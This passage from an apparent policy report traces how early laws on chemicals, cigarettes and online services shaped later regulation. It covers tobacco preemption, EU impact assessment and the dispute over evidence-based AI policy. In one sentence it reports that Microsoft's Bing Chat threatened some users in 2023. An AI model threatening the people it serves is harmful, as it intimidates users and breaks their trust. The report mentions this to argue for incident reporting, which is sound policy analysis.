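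These laws could repeat one mistake of the 1976 chemicals act. If companies must disclose their test results but can choose which tests to run, those that look hardest for dangers have the most to disclose, which gives them a reason to test less. Leading AI developers do test their models and publish many of the results, so this incentive has not affected them as it did chemical companies. It might have more effect on a company that is short of money or trying to catch up.

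Neither the race frame nor the growth frame alone explains why AI has no approval requirement. Americans can sell most products without permission, and drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants are exceptions that Congress created one at a time. AI needed no approval by default, just as critics of leaded petrol already had the burden of proof before the conference began. Framing could still have made Congress less willing to create another exception.

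The EU's AI Act (2024) requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, to check that each system meets the law's requirements before they put it on the market. In most cases they do this without an outside examiner. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for serious dangers and reduce the risks they find, but they do not need official approval to release a model. The Commission can later require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The division of work is similar under REACH, where companies supply the information and officials must usually justify a restriction.

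The act gives general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. High-risk systems already on sale when the rules for them begin are exempt indefinitely unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. The EU has since postponed them, which gives companies longer to put systems on the market under the exemption.

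Exempting older models may matter less than exempting older chemicals, because companies replace their leading models within months while a solvent can stay in use for decades. But an employer or hospital may keep the same software for hiring or medical decisions for many years. And once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them, and neither a deadline nor a recall can retrieve the copies.

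## How a weak early law blocks stronger ones: cigarettes

A law can forbid stronger rules altogether, which is worse than placing the burden of proof on officials. Congress passed such a law on cigarettes in 1965. It required a mild health warning on every packet and barred federal agencies, states and cities from requiring any other health warning. Later Congresses changed the law but never removed the bar completely.

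### The fight over the first warning

In January 1954, after newspapers reported that tar from cigarette smoke caused tumours in mice, most of the large American cigarette companies ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers that nobody had proved that smoking caused lung cancer. They also said they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and promised to pay for research. They presented the problem as a gap in scientific knowledge and more study as the remedy. The makers of leaded petrol had taken much the same position in 1925.

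*Actions of the Congress and the Federal Government on Smoking and Health* (Klebe, 1979) describes a study group that two federal institutes and two medical charities formed in 1956. The group reviewed 16 studies from five countries and concluded that heavy smoking was a cause of lung cancer. The surgeon general agreed in 1957, but Congress was unwilling to act. According to Mother Jones, when Representative John Blatnik proposed new powers against deceptive tobacco advertising, the House refused to give the bill a hearing and dissolved the subcommittee he chaired.

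In 1962 the surgeon general, Luther Terry, chose ten scientists and doctors to review the evidence on smoking again. He let both the tobacco industry and the health organisations veto any candidate without giving a reason, and excluded anyone who had already taken a public position. This made the committee's report, published in January 1964, hard to dismiss as the work of campaigners. The committee concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men and linked it to a 70 per cent increase in men's death rates. It called for "appropriate remedial action" but didn't specify any. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, again offered to support more research.

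The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced a week later that it planned to require warnings. Its early drafts mentioned death rates, which worried the companies, as Friedman (2025) recounts in *When Cigarette Warning Labels Led to a Crackdown on Smoking*. In June 1964 the FTC issued a final rule covering both packets and advertisements. The House commerce committee asked the FTC to delay the rule, and it agreed. Congress then passed its own law, the *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965).

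| Rule | Warning | Where it had to appear |
|---|---|---|
| FTC rule, 1964 (never took effect) | Companies could choose the words, but had to disclose that smoking is "dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases" | Packets and advertisements |
| 1965 act | "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" | Packets |
| 1969 act | "Warning: The Surgeon General Has Determined That Cigarette Smoking Is Dangerous to Your Health" | Packets |

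In 1965, Congress removed the mentions of death and cancer from the cigarette warning and changed "is dangerous" to "may be hazardous". It required no warning on packets made for export.

The act's preemption clause barred anyone from requiring a statement about smoking and health on packets other than the official one. For cigarettes with the official label, it also provided that "No statement relating to smoking and health shall be required in the advertising". The Senate had voted for a three-year ban on requiring warnings in advertising, and the House for a permanent one. They settled on a ban that would expire in July 1969. The part about packets had no expiry date.

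Some members of Congress asked President Johnson to veto the bill because it protected "only the cigarette industry", but Johnson signed it.

### Tobacco-state votes or framing?

The historian Sarah Milov told Friedman that the tobacco companies adopted a general strategy of having Congress preempt the agencies, because Congress was friendlier to them. It was friendlier partly because some members came from tobacco states. Harold Cooley of North Carolina, for example, chaired the House agriculture committee and used it to promote a bill for more research on tobacco.

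In March 1964, two months after the surgeon general's report, a senator from Delaware proposed ending the federal price support for tobacco, which cost about $40 million a year. Senators from Kentucky and North Carolina replied that this would ruin farmers and make cigarettes cheaper, so people would smoke more. The Senate sided with them and rejected the proposal by 63 votes to 26.

But tobacco states could not have passed the 1965 act alone. Six states grew most of the country's tobacco and had only 12 senators, while the Senate first passed its bill by 72 votes to 5. Other supporters may have been trading favours to protect farm programmes for cotton and wheat, or they may have seen the bill as a health measure. The roll call can't separate these motives, because the same bill required a warning and limited other warnings. Senator Maurine Neuberger had offered a bill that would have let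 the FTC set standards for labels and advertising, but the commerce committee sent the Senate the weaker one.

The growth frame appeared in both the industry's publicity and the act. One campaign described tobacco as "a vital U.S. Industry" and stressed the taxes it brought in, according to the University of Delaware. The act's two declared purposes are to inform the public and to protect "commerce and the national economy" as far as the warning allows, including from "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" rules. But this wording, like any reason given in an official document, is weak evidence of what persuaded legislators.

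Tobacco-state power probably explains why Congress stepped in better than framing does, since the House had blocked Blatnik's bill years before this publicity campaign. Framing may explain more about the form of the compromise. Legislators with no tobacco farmers to please could defend a uniform national warning to voters. Doubt about the science also helped, because some senators thought the surgeon general's report relied too much on statistical associations. Even the FTC's chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, who wanted warnings in advertisements, was willing to accept a three-year delay while researchers learned more.

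### Informed choice as a defence

In 1954 the companies had argued that smoking might well be harmless. A warning label suits a different frame, in which smoking carries a known risk and adults decide for themselves whether to take it. If people lack only information, informing them is enough, and further rules interfere with their choice.

Congress followed this reasoning in the 1965 act, which declares that the public "may be adequately informed" by a warning on each packet. It thus defined one short sentence as enough information, although Dixon had told the Senate that people also needed warnings in advertisements.

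The warning labels also helped the companies in court. Americans can sue a manufacturer under state law for failing to warn them of a danger. From 1966 the companies could answer that smokers had seen a warning on every packet they bought. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) calls the labels an important legal defence for the industry. All three are committed opponents of the industry, and Eubanks had led the federal government's case against it, but Friedman also reports that the companies saw this advantage.

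Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey woman who had smoked since 1942 and developed lung cancer, sued three companies in 1983. In 1988 a jury decided that one of them should have warned her before 1966. It also found that she had knowingly accepted the danger and was 80 per cent responsible for her illness, so her estate received nothing on that claim. The companies had also defeated the lawsuits that smokers brought before there was a label, so the label was not the only reason juries blamed smokers.

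In court, cigarette companies argued that smokers had made an informed choice, while the Tobacco Institute kept telling the public that the evidence of harm was inconclusive. The defence was awkward because a smoker who believed the Institute had not made an informed choice. The companies could make both arguments because juries and the public were different audiences.

Companies continued to appeal to choice for decades. In 1998 lawyers for Philip Morris proposed a system of regulation that would let adults "assume the *inherent* risks of smoking" and make the government responsible for keeping them informed. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016) analysed 65 papers on how the industry fought taxes and marketing limits. It cites 11 with warnings of a "nanny state" or a slippery slope, and 10 with predictions of lost sales or jobs. Personal choice was about as common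 a theme in this research as the growth frame.

### The 1969 act and the Cipollone case

The expiry date gave health campaigners a second chance, and by then they had better evidence for a stronger law, partly because the 1965 act required annual official reports on smoking. The first health report, in 1967, reviewed more than 2,000 new studies and found nothing that cast doubt on the surgeon general's conclusions.

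The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, had also found a way to act. In 1967 it ruled that stations carrying cigarette commercials must give significant time to the case against smoking. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling the next year.

By mid-1969 the FTC had revived its plan for warnings in advertisements, the FCC had proposed a ban on cigarette commercials, and the California Senate had voted to ban all cigarette advertising. Congress responded with the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, which President Nixon signed in April 1970. It strengthened the warning on packets and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. One version of the bill, shown by the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, would have added that smoking "May Cause Lung Cancer or Other Diseases", but the final label left this out.

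Congress also kept the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements for another two years and changed the clause that restricted the states. The 1965 clause had barred states from requiring a "statement". The new clause, which had no expiry date, barred them from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising or promotion.

Glantz and colleagues think the broadcasting ban was a bad bargain for public health. Once the commercials ended, stations no longer had to carry antismoking messages, which had influenced people more than the commercials did. Cigarette companies moved their advertising elsewhere.

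How much the new clause blocked remained unclear for more than 20 years. American courts recognise preemption when Congress states it expressly, and they sometimes infer it, for example when nobody could obey both the federal and state laws. They usually begin by presuming that Congress did not mean to override the states' powers over health and safety (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited*, 2009). The 1969 clause was express, but courts had not settled whether a jury's award of damages counted as a state "requirement".

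That question reached the Supreme Court in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992). In its ruling (available on FindLaw), the court observed that the companies had fought smokers' lawsuits since the 1950s but had apparently never before used the act's preemption clause as a defence. So the clause may have come to protect the companies from lawsuits without anyone in Congress having planned it.

Seven of the nine justices agreed that the 1965 act did not block any claims for damages. The court split over the 1969 act. Three justices would have let all of Cipollone's claims proceed, and two would have blocked them all. The other four, whose view decided the case, reasoned that having to pay damages can count as a requirement under the act because it is "a potent method of governing conduct and controlling policy". They then examined each claim separately.

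| Claim against the companies | Result under the 1969 act |
|---|---|
| Their advertising after 1969 should have included more or clearer warnings | Blocked |
| Their advertising played down the official warning | Blocked |
| They were negligent in testing, research or other work unrelated to advertising | Survived |
| They made false statements of fact, including in advertising | Survived |
| They hid facts that state law required them to disclose by other means, such as to an agency | Survived |
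| They broke a promise about their cigarettes (breach of express warranty) | Survived |
| They conspired to mislead the public | Survived |

Smokers had lost the simplest claim, that the companies' advertisements should have told them more. To win on fraud or conspiracy, they had to show that a company had lied, which usually meant getting its private files. Few people could pay for that kind of lawsuit. Cipollone had died in 1984, and the family dropped the case in late 1992 without collecting any damages.

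The clause also blocked state rules. Massachusetts banned outdoor cigarette advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001). The state had argued that it was regulating the location of the advertisements and not their content, but the court read the clause as covering both.

### Making future laws harder to start

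Ulucanlar and colleagues list the results that tobacco companies want when a government proposes a rule. Companies may try to defeat, delay or weaken it, and later to overturn or avoid it. They may also try to make future rules harder to propose or pass, which the study calls foreclosing. It gives examples of four methods:

- **Preemption:** in the 1980s and 1990s the companies backed state laws that stopped towns and cities from passing strong tobacco rules.
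- **Agreements:** in South Carolina, a policy group allied with the industry persuaded legislators and health groups to promise not to seek higher tobacco taxes or new controls.
- **Changes to how laws begin:** Philip Morris tried to make it harder for Colorado citizens to put tobacco measures to a public vote.
- **Voluntary codes:** in many countries the industry offered its own marketing codes and youth education programmes in place of regulation.

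Tobacco companies also lobbied over how the EU assesses the effects of proposed laws, which could obstruct rules on any subject.

Companies can block future rules more easily than they can defeat regulation outright, because they can offer something in return. In 1965 health campaigners got a warning on every packet straight away, but the deal also blocked rules that nobody had written yet. The people who would have wanted those rules often had no part in the deal.

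The study does not measure how often foreclosing works. Ulucanlar and colleagues began by rejecting the view that companies take part in policymaking honestly, and most of the papers they used concern rich countries, with some going back to the 1970s. A voluntary code may sometimes be the best that campaigners can get, and a company that offers one may only want to avoid a bad law. Preemption is the easiest of the four methods to test, because some American states adopted it and others did not.

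### What happened where states barred local rules

Federal law left states and cities free to restrict where people smoked, and many cities did so. The industry had less influence over city councils than over state legislatures. From 1985, it encouraged states to bar stricter local rules, arguing that they hurt restaurants and bars and that businesses in different towns should compete on equal terms.

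*The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions on Public Health* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) compared 18 states that preempted local smoking restrictions at the end of 2001 with the other states and the District of Columbia. It examined the number of local rules, the share of indoor workers whose workplaces were completely smoke-free, and public support for smoking bans. It counted people as supporters if they wanted smoking banned in at least four of six kinds of indoor place. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if preemption had no effect.

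| Outcome | No preemption | Preemption | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of local smoking rules per state | 80.8 | 34.8 | Over 0.05 |
| Indoor workers with smoke-free workplaces | 72.4% | 69.1% | 0.06 |
| Adults who support bans | 68.8% | 62.2% | 0.05 |
| Current smokers who support bans | 44.1% | 35.6% | 0.02 |

The gap in local rules depends heavily on a few states, including California with 706 rules and Massachusetts with 471. Six of the 18 states with preemption had fewer than ten local rules, as did ten of the other 33, which is nearly the same proportion.

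The result also depends on how researchers classify California. Mowery and colleagues counted it as a state without preemption, but Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control*, count it as having preempted local workplace rules throughout 1999–2021. Moving California to the other group changes the averages to about 70 rules for states with preemption and 61 for those without. The averages are therefore poor evidence that preemption discourages local rules. They don't show that it encourages them either, because many of California's local rules may be older than its 1994 smoking law.

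The difference among smokers is the firmest result. Mowery and colleagues suggest that people become more favourable to smoking bans when their town debates one and they then live under it. If so, preemption would block both the rule and the experience that makes such rules popular. But the survey covered a single period, and preemption may have been easier to pass where smokers already disliked bans. The study controlled for each state's region, tobacco tax and smoking laws, but these may not fully capture local attitudes.

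A study in Oregon allows a closer comparison because the state barred new local smoking rules but let existing ones stand. Non-smoking restaurant and bar workers in towns barred from adopting rules had higher levels of a tobacco-specific carcinogen in their bodies than those in towns that already had them.

Chakraborty and colleagues followed states over time and found that preemption was associated with roughly four fewer places per state passing smoke-free workplace laws over a decade. More places often passed these laws after a state repealed preemption. The number rose from two during preemption to 27 afterwards in Illinois, and from none to 21 in Louisiana. But Nevada and Rhode Island had none before or after repeal. Some of the later laws may reflect a change in opinion that had already led the state to repeal preemption.

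Preemption can increase protection when a national or state law sets a minimum and leaves lower governments free to go further, because it covers people in places that would otherwise do nothing. The 1965 cigarette label was both a minimum and a maximum, so states couldn't require a stronger one. The same distinction applies to some companies' proposals that Congress override state AI laws.

State preemption laws can be repealed. Delaware repealed its bar on local smoking rules in 2002, and eight other states had fully or partly repealed theirs by the end of 2011. But half of the 18 states that Mowery and colleagues studied had kept preemption for more than ten years by 2001, and 12 states still had it in 2011.

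### How the constraint loosened

The fraud claims that survived *Cipollone* depended on evidence of what the companies knew, and later lawsuits produced it. According to Ulucanlar and colleagues, American litigation has made more than 14 million internal industry documents public. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that Philip Morris and other companies had violated racketeering law. An appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2009 and found that the companies had made false public statements and "knew of their falsity" at the time. That finding makes it hard to argue that smokers made an informed choice.

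State governments found another way around the defence that smokers had chosen to smoke. Starting with Mississippi in 1994, they sued to recover their own costs of treating sick smokers through Medicaid. In November 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop advertising on billboards. A state law banning cigarette billboards would probably have been struck down in court, as Massachusetts's limits on advertising near schools were, but preemption did not stop companies from accepting a ban in a contract.

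In 1996 the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine, and issued limits on marketing them to young people. The companies sued, and in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the tobacco-specific laws Congress had passed since 1965 left no room for the FDA to regulate tobacco. The labelling act thus helped to block much stronger regulation that its preemption clause did not mention.

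In June 2009, Congress gave the FDA the authority to set standards for cigarettes, reduce their nicotine (though not to zero) and review new products before companies sell them. The act also required large graphic warnings. Philip Morris supported it, and Glantz and colleagues argue that health groups gave away too much. The groups had negotiated the basic terms several years earlier, when they expected Republicans to control the government for a long time, and they did not reopen them after the Democrats won in 2008. Products on sale by 15 February 2007 did not have to pass the review, which is another example of a law exempting existing products.

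The 2009 act still leaves product standards, review before sale, labelling and manufacturing to the federal government, and states cannot add their own requirements in these areas (Justia, *2024 U.S. Code*, 2024). States can tax tobacco and restrict who may buy it and where people may use it, and the act does not change their product liability laws.

The act only partly repealed the preemption of state advertising rules, although Glantz and colleagues describe it as a repeal. The 1969 clause remains in the current text on GovInfo, with an exception for limits on the "time, place, and manner, but not content" of advertising. A state can therefore ban cigarette posters near schools but cannot require the posters to carry a health warning.

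States also kept the power to pass stricter rules on sales than the federal ones (O'Neill Institute, 2022). The 2009 act banned fruit and sweet flavours in cigarettes, but not menthol. Glantz and colleagues report that about 70 per cent of the cigarettes smoked by African Americans contained menthol. Massachusetts and California have since banned shops from selling menthol cigarettes.

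## How rules for judging new regulation favour one frame

The cigarette acts blocked stronger rules on a single product. Companies have also tried to change the procedure officials follow when considering any new rule. If the procedure makes officials count the costs to business carefully and the harm prevented only roughly, they will work within the growth frame whether or not they believe in it.

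*Why meta-regulation matters for public health* (Lauber and Brooks, 2023) defines meta-regulation as "the rules that govern the rules" and describes attempts to change them as lobbying "one level up". The best-documented attempt is British American Tobacco's (BAT) campaign in the 1990s to change the European Union's treaty.

### What British American Tobacco wanted

*Working the System* (Smith, Fooks and colleagues, 2010) reconstructs the campaign from files that American lawsuits had forced tobacco companies to publish. The researchers reviewed almost 6,800 documents, mostly BAT's, and found 714 about BAT's attempts to change how Europe makes rules. They also interviewed 16 people, half of whom worked or had worked at the European Commission.

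By the mid-1990s BAT feared that European governments would ban smoking in public places and tobacco advertising. Its managers wanted officials to put every proposal through a risk assessment, which would estimate how much danger a hazard posed, and then a cost-benefit analysis, which would compare the effects of a rule, preferably in money. BAT staff saw an advantage in this, explaining in an internal document that a government that wanted to ban smoking in public would have to make a "convincing case" that other people's smoke harmed non-smokers and that a ban would bring significant health benefits.

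The managers had learned this approach from Philip Morris, which had used it in the United States to contest the official classification of second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer. They and their allies also wanted to limit the precautionary principle, under which officials should act against a serious or irreversible danger before scientists agree that it is real.

Consultants at Charles Barker warned BAT that the plan could backfire, because environmental campaigners might take over any new guidelines and a risk assessment might confirm that second-hand smoke was dangerous. They also advised the company to work through a "front" organisation and to recruit well-known companies from other industries.

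BAT followed the second piece of advice. By autumn 1996 it was talking to Shell, British Petroleum, the chemical company ICI and two drug companies. It also approached the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, which set up a Risk Assessment Forum for BAT and its allies. Bayer, Dow, Coca-Cola, Mars and many others joined the forum or attended its events. David Byrne, the EU's health commissioner from 1999 to 2004, told Smith and colleagues that he would be "absolutely astonished" to learn that the centre had been advocating for the tobacco industry.

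### The change to the EU treaty

EU governments renegotiated the treaty in 1996 and 1997. The companies lobbied Britain and Germany, which already favoured cost-benefit analysis, and Ireland and the Netherlands, which each held the EU presidency during the talks. The European Policy Centre and UNICE, the European employers' federation, asked the negotiators to make cost-benefit analysis legally binding.

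They got something vaguer in the Treaty of Amsterdam, signed in October 1997, which included a protocol that Britain had proposed. Under the protocol, the Commission was to consult widely before proposing laws, and to take account of the need for burdens on governments, businesses and citizens to be "minimised and proportionate to the objective to be achieved". The passage BAT copied into its files mentions neither cost-benefit analysis nor risk assessment, but BAT staff wrote that the EU now had a framework that required both, and called this "an important victory in a key trade bloc".

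Because officials could interpret the protocol in several ways, the campaign continued. BAT helped organise a conference on the subject in April 1998 and agreed to fund it. The British government officially backed the event, and BAT kept its own role well hidden. The Commission later asked the European Policy Centre for a paper on the Commission's assessment methods. The centre's forum, whose steering group a BAT executive had chaired, helped write it. In 2002 the Commission began to use an "integrated" impact assessment, meant to cover economic, environmental and social effects.

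It is hard to tell how much of this would have happened without BAT. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that UNICE already supported cost-benefit analysis in 1995 and might have pressed for it anyway. Some governments also wanted to restrain the Commission for their own reasons. The staff who wrote of a victory had an interest in exaggerating their success. The files are much better evidence of what BAT intended and how it hid its involvement than of how much it changed, so they cannot establish Smith and colleagues' conclusion that BAT and other large companies "fundamentally altered" EU policymaking.

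### Why costs are easier to count than benefits

Suppose a rule required 20 companies to test their products, at a cost of €2 million a year each, or €40 million in total. If the tests reduced the yearly chance of a €60 billion disaster from two in 1,000 to one in 1,000, they would save an average of €60 million a year, €20 million more than they cost.

The companies can support the €40 million cost with invoices and salaries, but nobody can measure the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the tests reduced that chance by only one in 2,000, the benefit would be €30 million and the rule would no longer be worth its cost. An official who includes only well-supported figures will therefore list the cost as €40 million and describe the benefit only in words.

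The companies also supply the cost figure. If they overstate it by half, the estimated cost rises to €60 million and the net benefit disappears. They have more reason to answer a consultation too, because each stands to lose €2 million. The benefit to each of the EU's 450 million or so people is about 13 cents a year, which will persuade few of them to respond.

Smith and colleagues describe two more difficulties. Analysts have no agreed way to put a price on a life, and an assessment gives opponents repeated chances to delay a decision by challenging it.

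The chemical industry used assessments against REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. After the Commission published its plans in 2003, the industry hired consultants to estimate the costs. One firm, Arthur D. Little, was already working for the German chemical industry when the Commission's research department hired it to produce an official assessment. It used the same methods for both clients, and its estimate of the cost to industry was 300 to 600 times the Commission's most conservative figure. The Commission later included three industry-sponsored studies in its own assessment. Smith and colleagues think this helped the industry delay and weaken REACH.

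A review of the 137 impact assessments that the European Commission carried out in 2005 and 2006 found that more than half never used the word "health", even though the EU treaty requires a high level of health protection in all EU policies. Some of the proposals may have had little to do with health, and an assessment can discuss injuries or pollution without using the word. The review also can't show whether officials paid more attention to health before 1997. But other reviews found that economic effects received the most attention, as one would expect from the numerical example.

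### The case for impact assessment

Supporters argue that impact assessment makes decisions more transparent, rational and democratic. Officials who skip it still have to weigh costs and benefits, but nobody outside can check how. In the example above, an official who heard only from the 20 companies might never have asked what a disaster would cost. The Commission says its current system, Better Regulation, "is not about regulating or deregulating" but about the quality of laws.

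Lauber and Brooks also point out that Better Regulation is not part of EU law. Opponents can cite a poor assessment to attack a proposal, but they have no legal basis for overturning a law that failed to comply with the system. American judges, by contrast, struck down most of the asbestos ban on such grounds.

Other parts of the system are harder to defend as neutral. Under its "one in, one out" policy, the Commission offsets the burdens of a new law by removing equivalent burdens in the same policy area. Only costs count, so the Commission has to offset a law's costs even if its benefits are ten times as large. The Commission also considers how each proposal would affect companies' ability and incentive to innovate. A Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the assessments, and a proposal that it rejects twice can proceed only with a Commission vice-president's permission. According to disclosures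 from senior officials and the board, no outside organisation had more meetings about Better Regulation between 2015 and 2022 than BusinessEurope, formerly UNICE.

Companies can also use these procedures to promote the growth frame directly. Britain consulted on plain packaging for cigarettes in 2012. *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’*, a study of the tobacco companies' submissions, quotes Philip Morris International's leaked plans to persuade people that the government's "focus needs to be on economy and growth". Britain introduced plain packs in 2016 anyway.

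Smith and colleagues reported that by 2010 tobacco companies had used impact assessment to delay EU tobacco laws but not to stop or significantly weaken them. The next tobacco directive took longer to prepare, which Peeters and colleagues attributed partly to its fuller assessment. The AI Act also went through impact assessment. So the growth frame may be built into the EU's procedure, but it seems to slow safety rules more than it prevents them. However, proposals that officials abandoned early because they expected a poor assessment would leave little trace.

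### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

People who argue over AI law often disagree about how much evidence a legislature needs before it acts. In September 2024, during the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable AI models, seventeen researchers argued for a demanding standard in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argue that scientists still understand little about the risks of AI, and that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the danger it addresses might do more harm than good. They conclude that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard".

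They want researchers to study marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technologies. If a model gives someone instructions for making a poison, for example, the marginal risk depends on whether that person could have found them with a search engine. They also object that existing policies apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, although there is "no solid evidence behind these numbers".

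Besides waiting, they favour more transparency from developers, testing for dangerous abilities, reports of harm after release and perhaps a registry of capable models. They also propose a blueprint matching possible discoveries, such as a particular dangerous ability, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether a discovery will happen could still agree on what to do if it does.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that requiring strong evidence before regulating delays the rules that would produce that evidence. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Some effects of AI are also hard to measure, and a record of safe use is weak evidence that a rare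 disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

Casper and colleagues therefore separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers work, for example by making them keep records. Uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 process measures, including three of the six safety measures used in this report: published safety plans, incident reporting and outside audits. Official power to block a model is not on their list. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

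They also argue that unless the law requires it, companies have a reason not to look for problems or record them, since lawyers could use the records against them in court. Before 2016, chemical companies had a similar reason to avoid cheap tests.

Companies might object that process rules are expensive and will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. They add that if the information later persuades legislators to go further, evidence-based policy will have worked as it should.

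Critics of the demand for more evidence compare it with the tobacco industry's tactics. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, who had been head of research at BAT and later broke with the company, wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". But by 1965 the surgeon general's committee had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. In 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that AI models would cause mass casualties, so a request for more research could be reasonable for AI even if it was an excuse in the case of smoking.

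Casper and colleagues also found that the statement omitted company ties for five of the 17 researchers, including a vice-president at Meta and several company founders. In October 2024 the group added a note saying that some members had other affiliations, without naming the affiliations. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to look closely at the group's argument, but they don't make it wrong.

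The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both want developers to disclose more, and they differ mainly over whether governments should require it now. Casper and colleagues complain that the 2024 statement gives regulators no particular role in registration, testing or incident reporting. But their own distinction is hard to apply to some rules. A duty to test a model before release governs how a company works, but it can also delay the product by weeks, so opponents could call it highly committal.

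The standard also depends on what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and comparisons with earlier technologies, as well as harm that has already happened. A legislature using this definition could act before a danger has harmed anyone, while one that accepted only observed harm would have to wait, much as American officials waited for proof that leaded petrol was dangerous.

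### Who gives evidence to regulators

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before they finish it. They also ask for comments on wider plans, as the White House did for its AI Action Plan. Some scholars fear that companies use this process for "information capture", gaining influence by supplying more technical material than anyone else can.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this idea on 13,698 comments about 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They removed duplicates and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, leaving 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. In a check on 101 documents the researchers had marked by hand, the model found 81 to 90 per cent of the marked material,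 depending on the type of citation, and about four-fifths of what it extracted was correct.

The table compares the number of sources each group cited with the number cited in a business comment of the same length. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| University | 2.4 | About 8 | No clear difference |
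| Civil society group | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | No clear difference |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | No clear difference | 3.3 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent them, cited law much more heavily, so companies may leave legal arguments to their associations. About half of business comments cited the company's own material, but other groups cited their own material about as often. Of all these self-citations, 55 per cent came from 38 commenters, including companies, universities and civil society groups.

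Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support for information capture. They also think that the companies' sparse use of evidence conflicts with their calls for evidence-based policy, and that those calls may be a way to delay rules. The second conclusion is much weaker because the researchers did not examine why commenters cited a source or check whether the companies that cited little were the ones demanding more evidence.

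The study also can't show whether the citations influenced anyone, since many of the proposals had not led to a rule. Tran and colleagues cite research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to comments, they didn't change the binding text. Companies can also reach officials through private meetings and testimony to Congress, as experts told Wei and colleagues in interviews. A company's estimate of what a rule would cost it often has no published source to cite, so a count of citations can miss the figure that matters most in a cost-benefit analysis.

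## How early exemptions create their own defenders: the internet

An early rule can also last because it creates groups that depend on it and defend it in later debates. Political scientists call this policy feedback. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) argues that policies affect politics in two main ways. They give people resources and incentives, and they provide information that encourages a particular understanding of politics.

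In a lightly regulated industry, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. A government exempts new firms from some duty, or decides not to impose one.
2. The firms grow, and design their products around the exemption.
3. Growth brings them money and users, and other businesses come to depend on them.
4. When someone proposes to end the exemption, the firms can pay lobbyists to oppose the change, and their users and business customers also stand to lose.

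By the fourth step, the exemption can last even if nobody believes the argument that first justified it. A legislator who never cared about the growth of the internet may still hesitate to vote for a law that could close a website many voters use. If this process is real, opposition to new rules should grow with the industry and come from people who gained from the exemption.

### Section 230 and the Zeran case

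In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, was legally responsible for a user's defamatory post because the company removed some posts from its message boards. A service that did not review posts had won a similar case four years earlier, so the law seemed to punish companies for trying to keep their sites decent. Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote a provision to fix this, and Congress enacted it in February 1996 as Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

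The main sentence of Section 230, which the Digital Media Law Project reproduces, bars anyone from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. Another part protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. Federal criminal law and copyright law still apply. Congress also wrote the growth frame into the law by declaring a policy of keeping the internet's free market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", alongside the aim of encouraging services to remove harmful posts.

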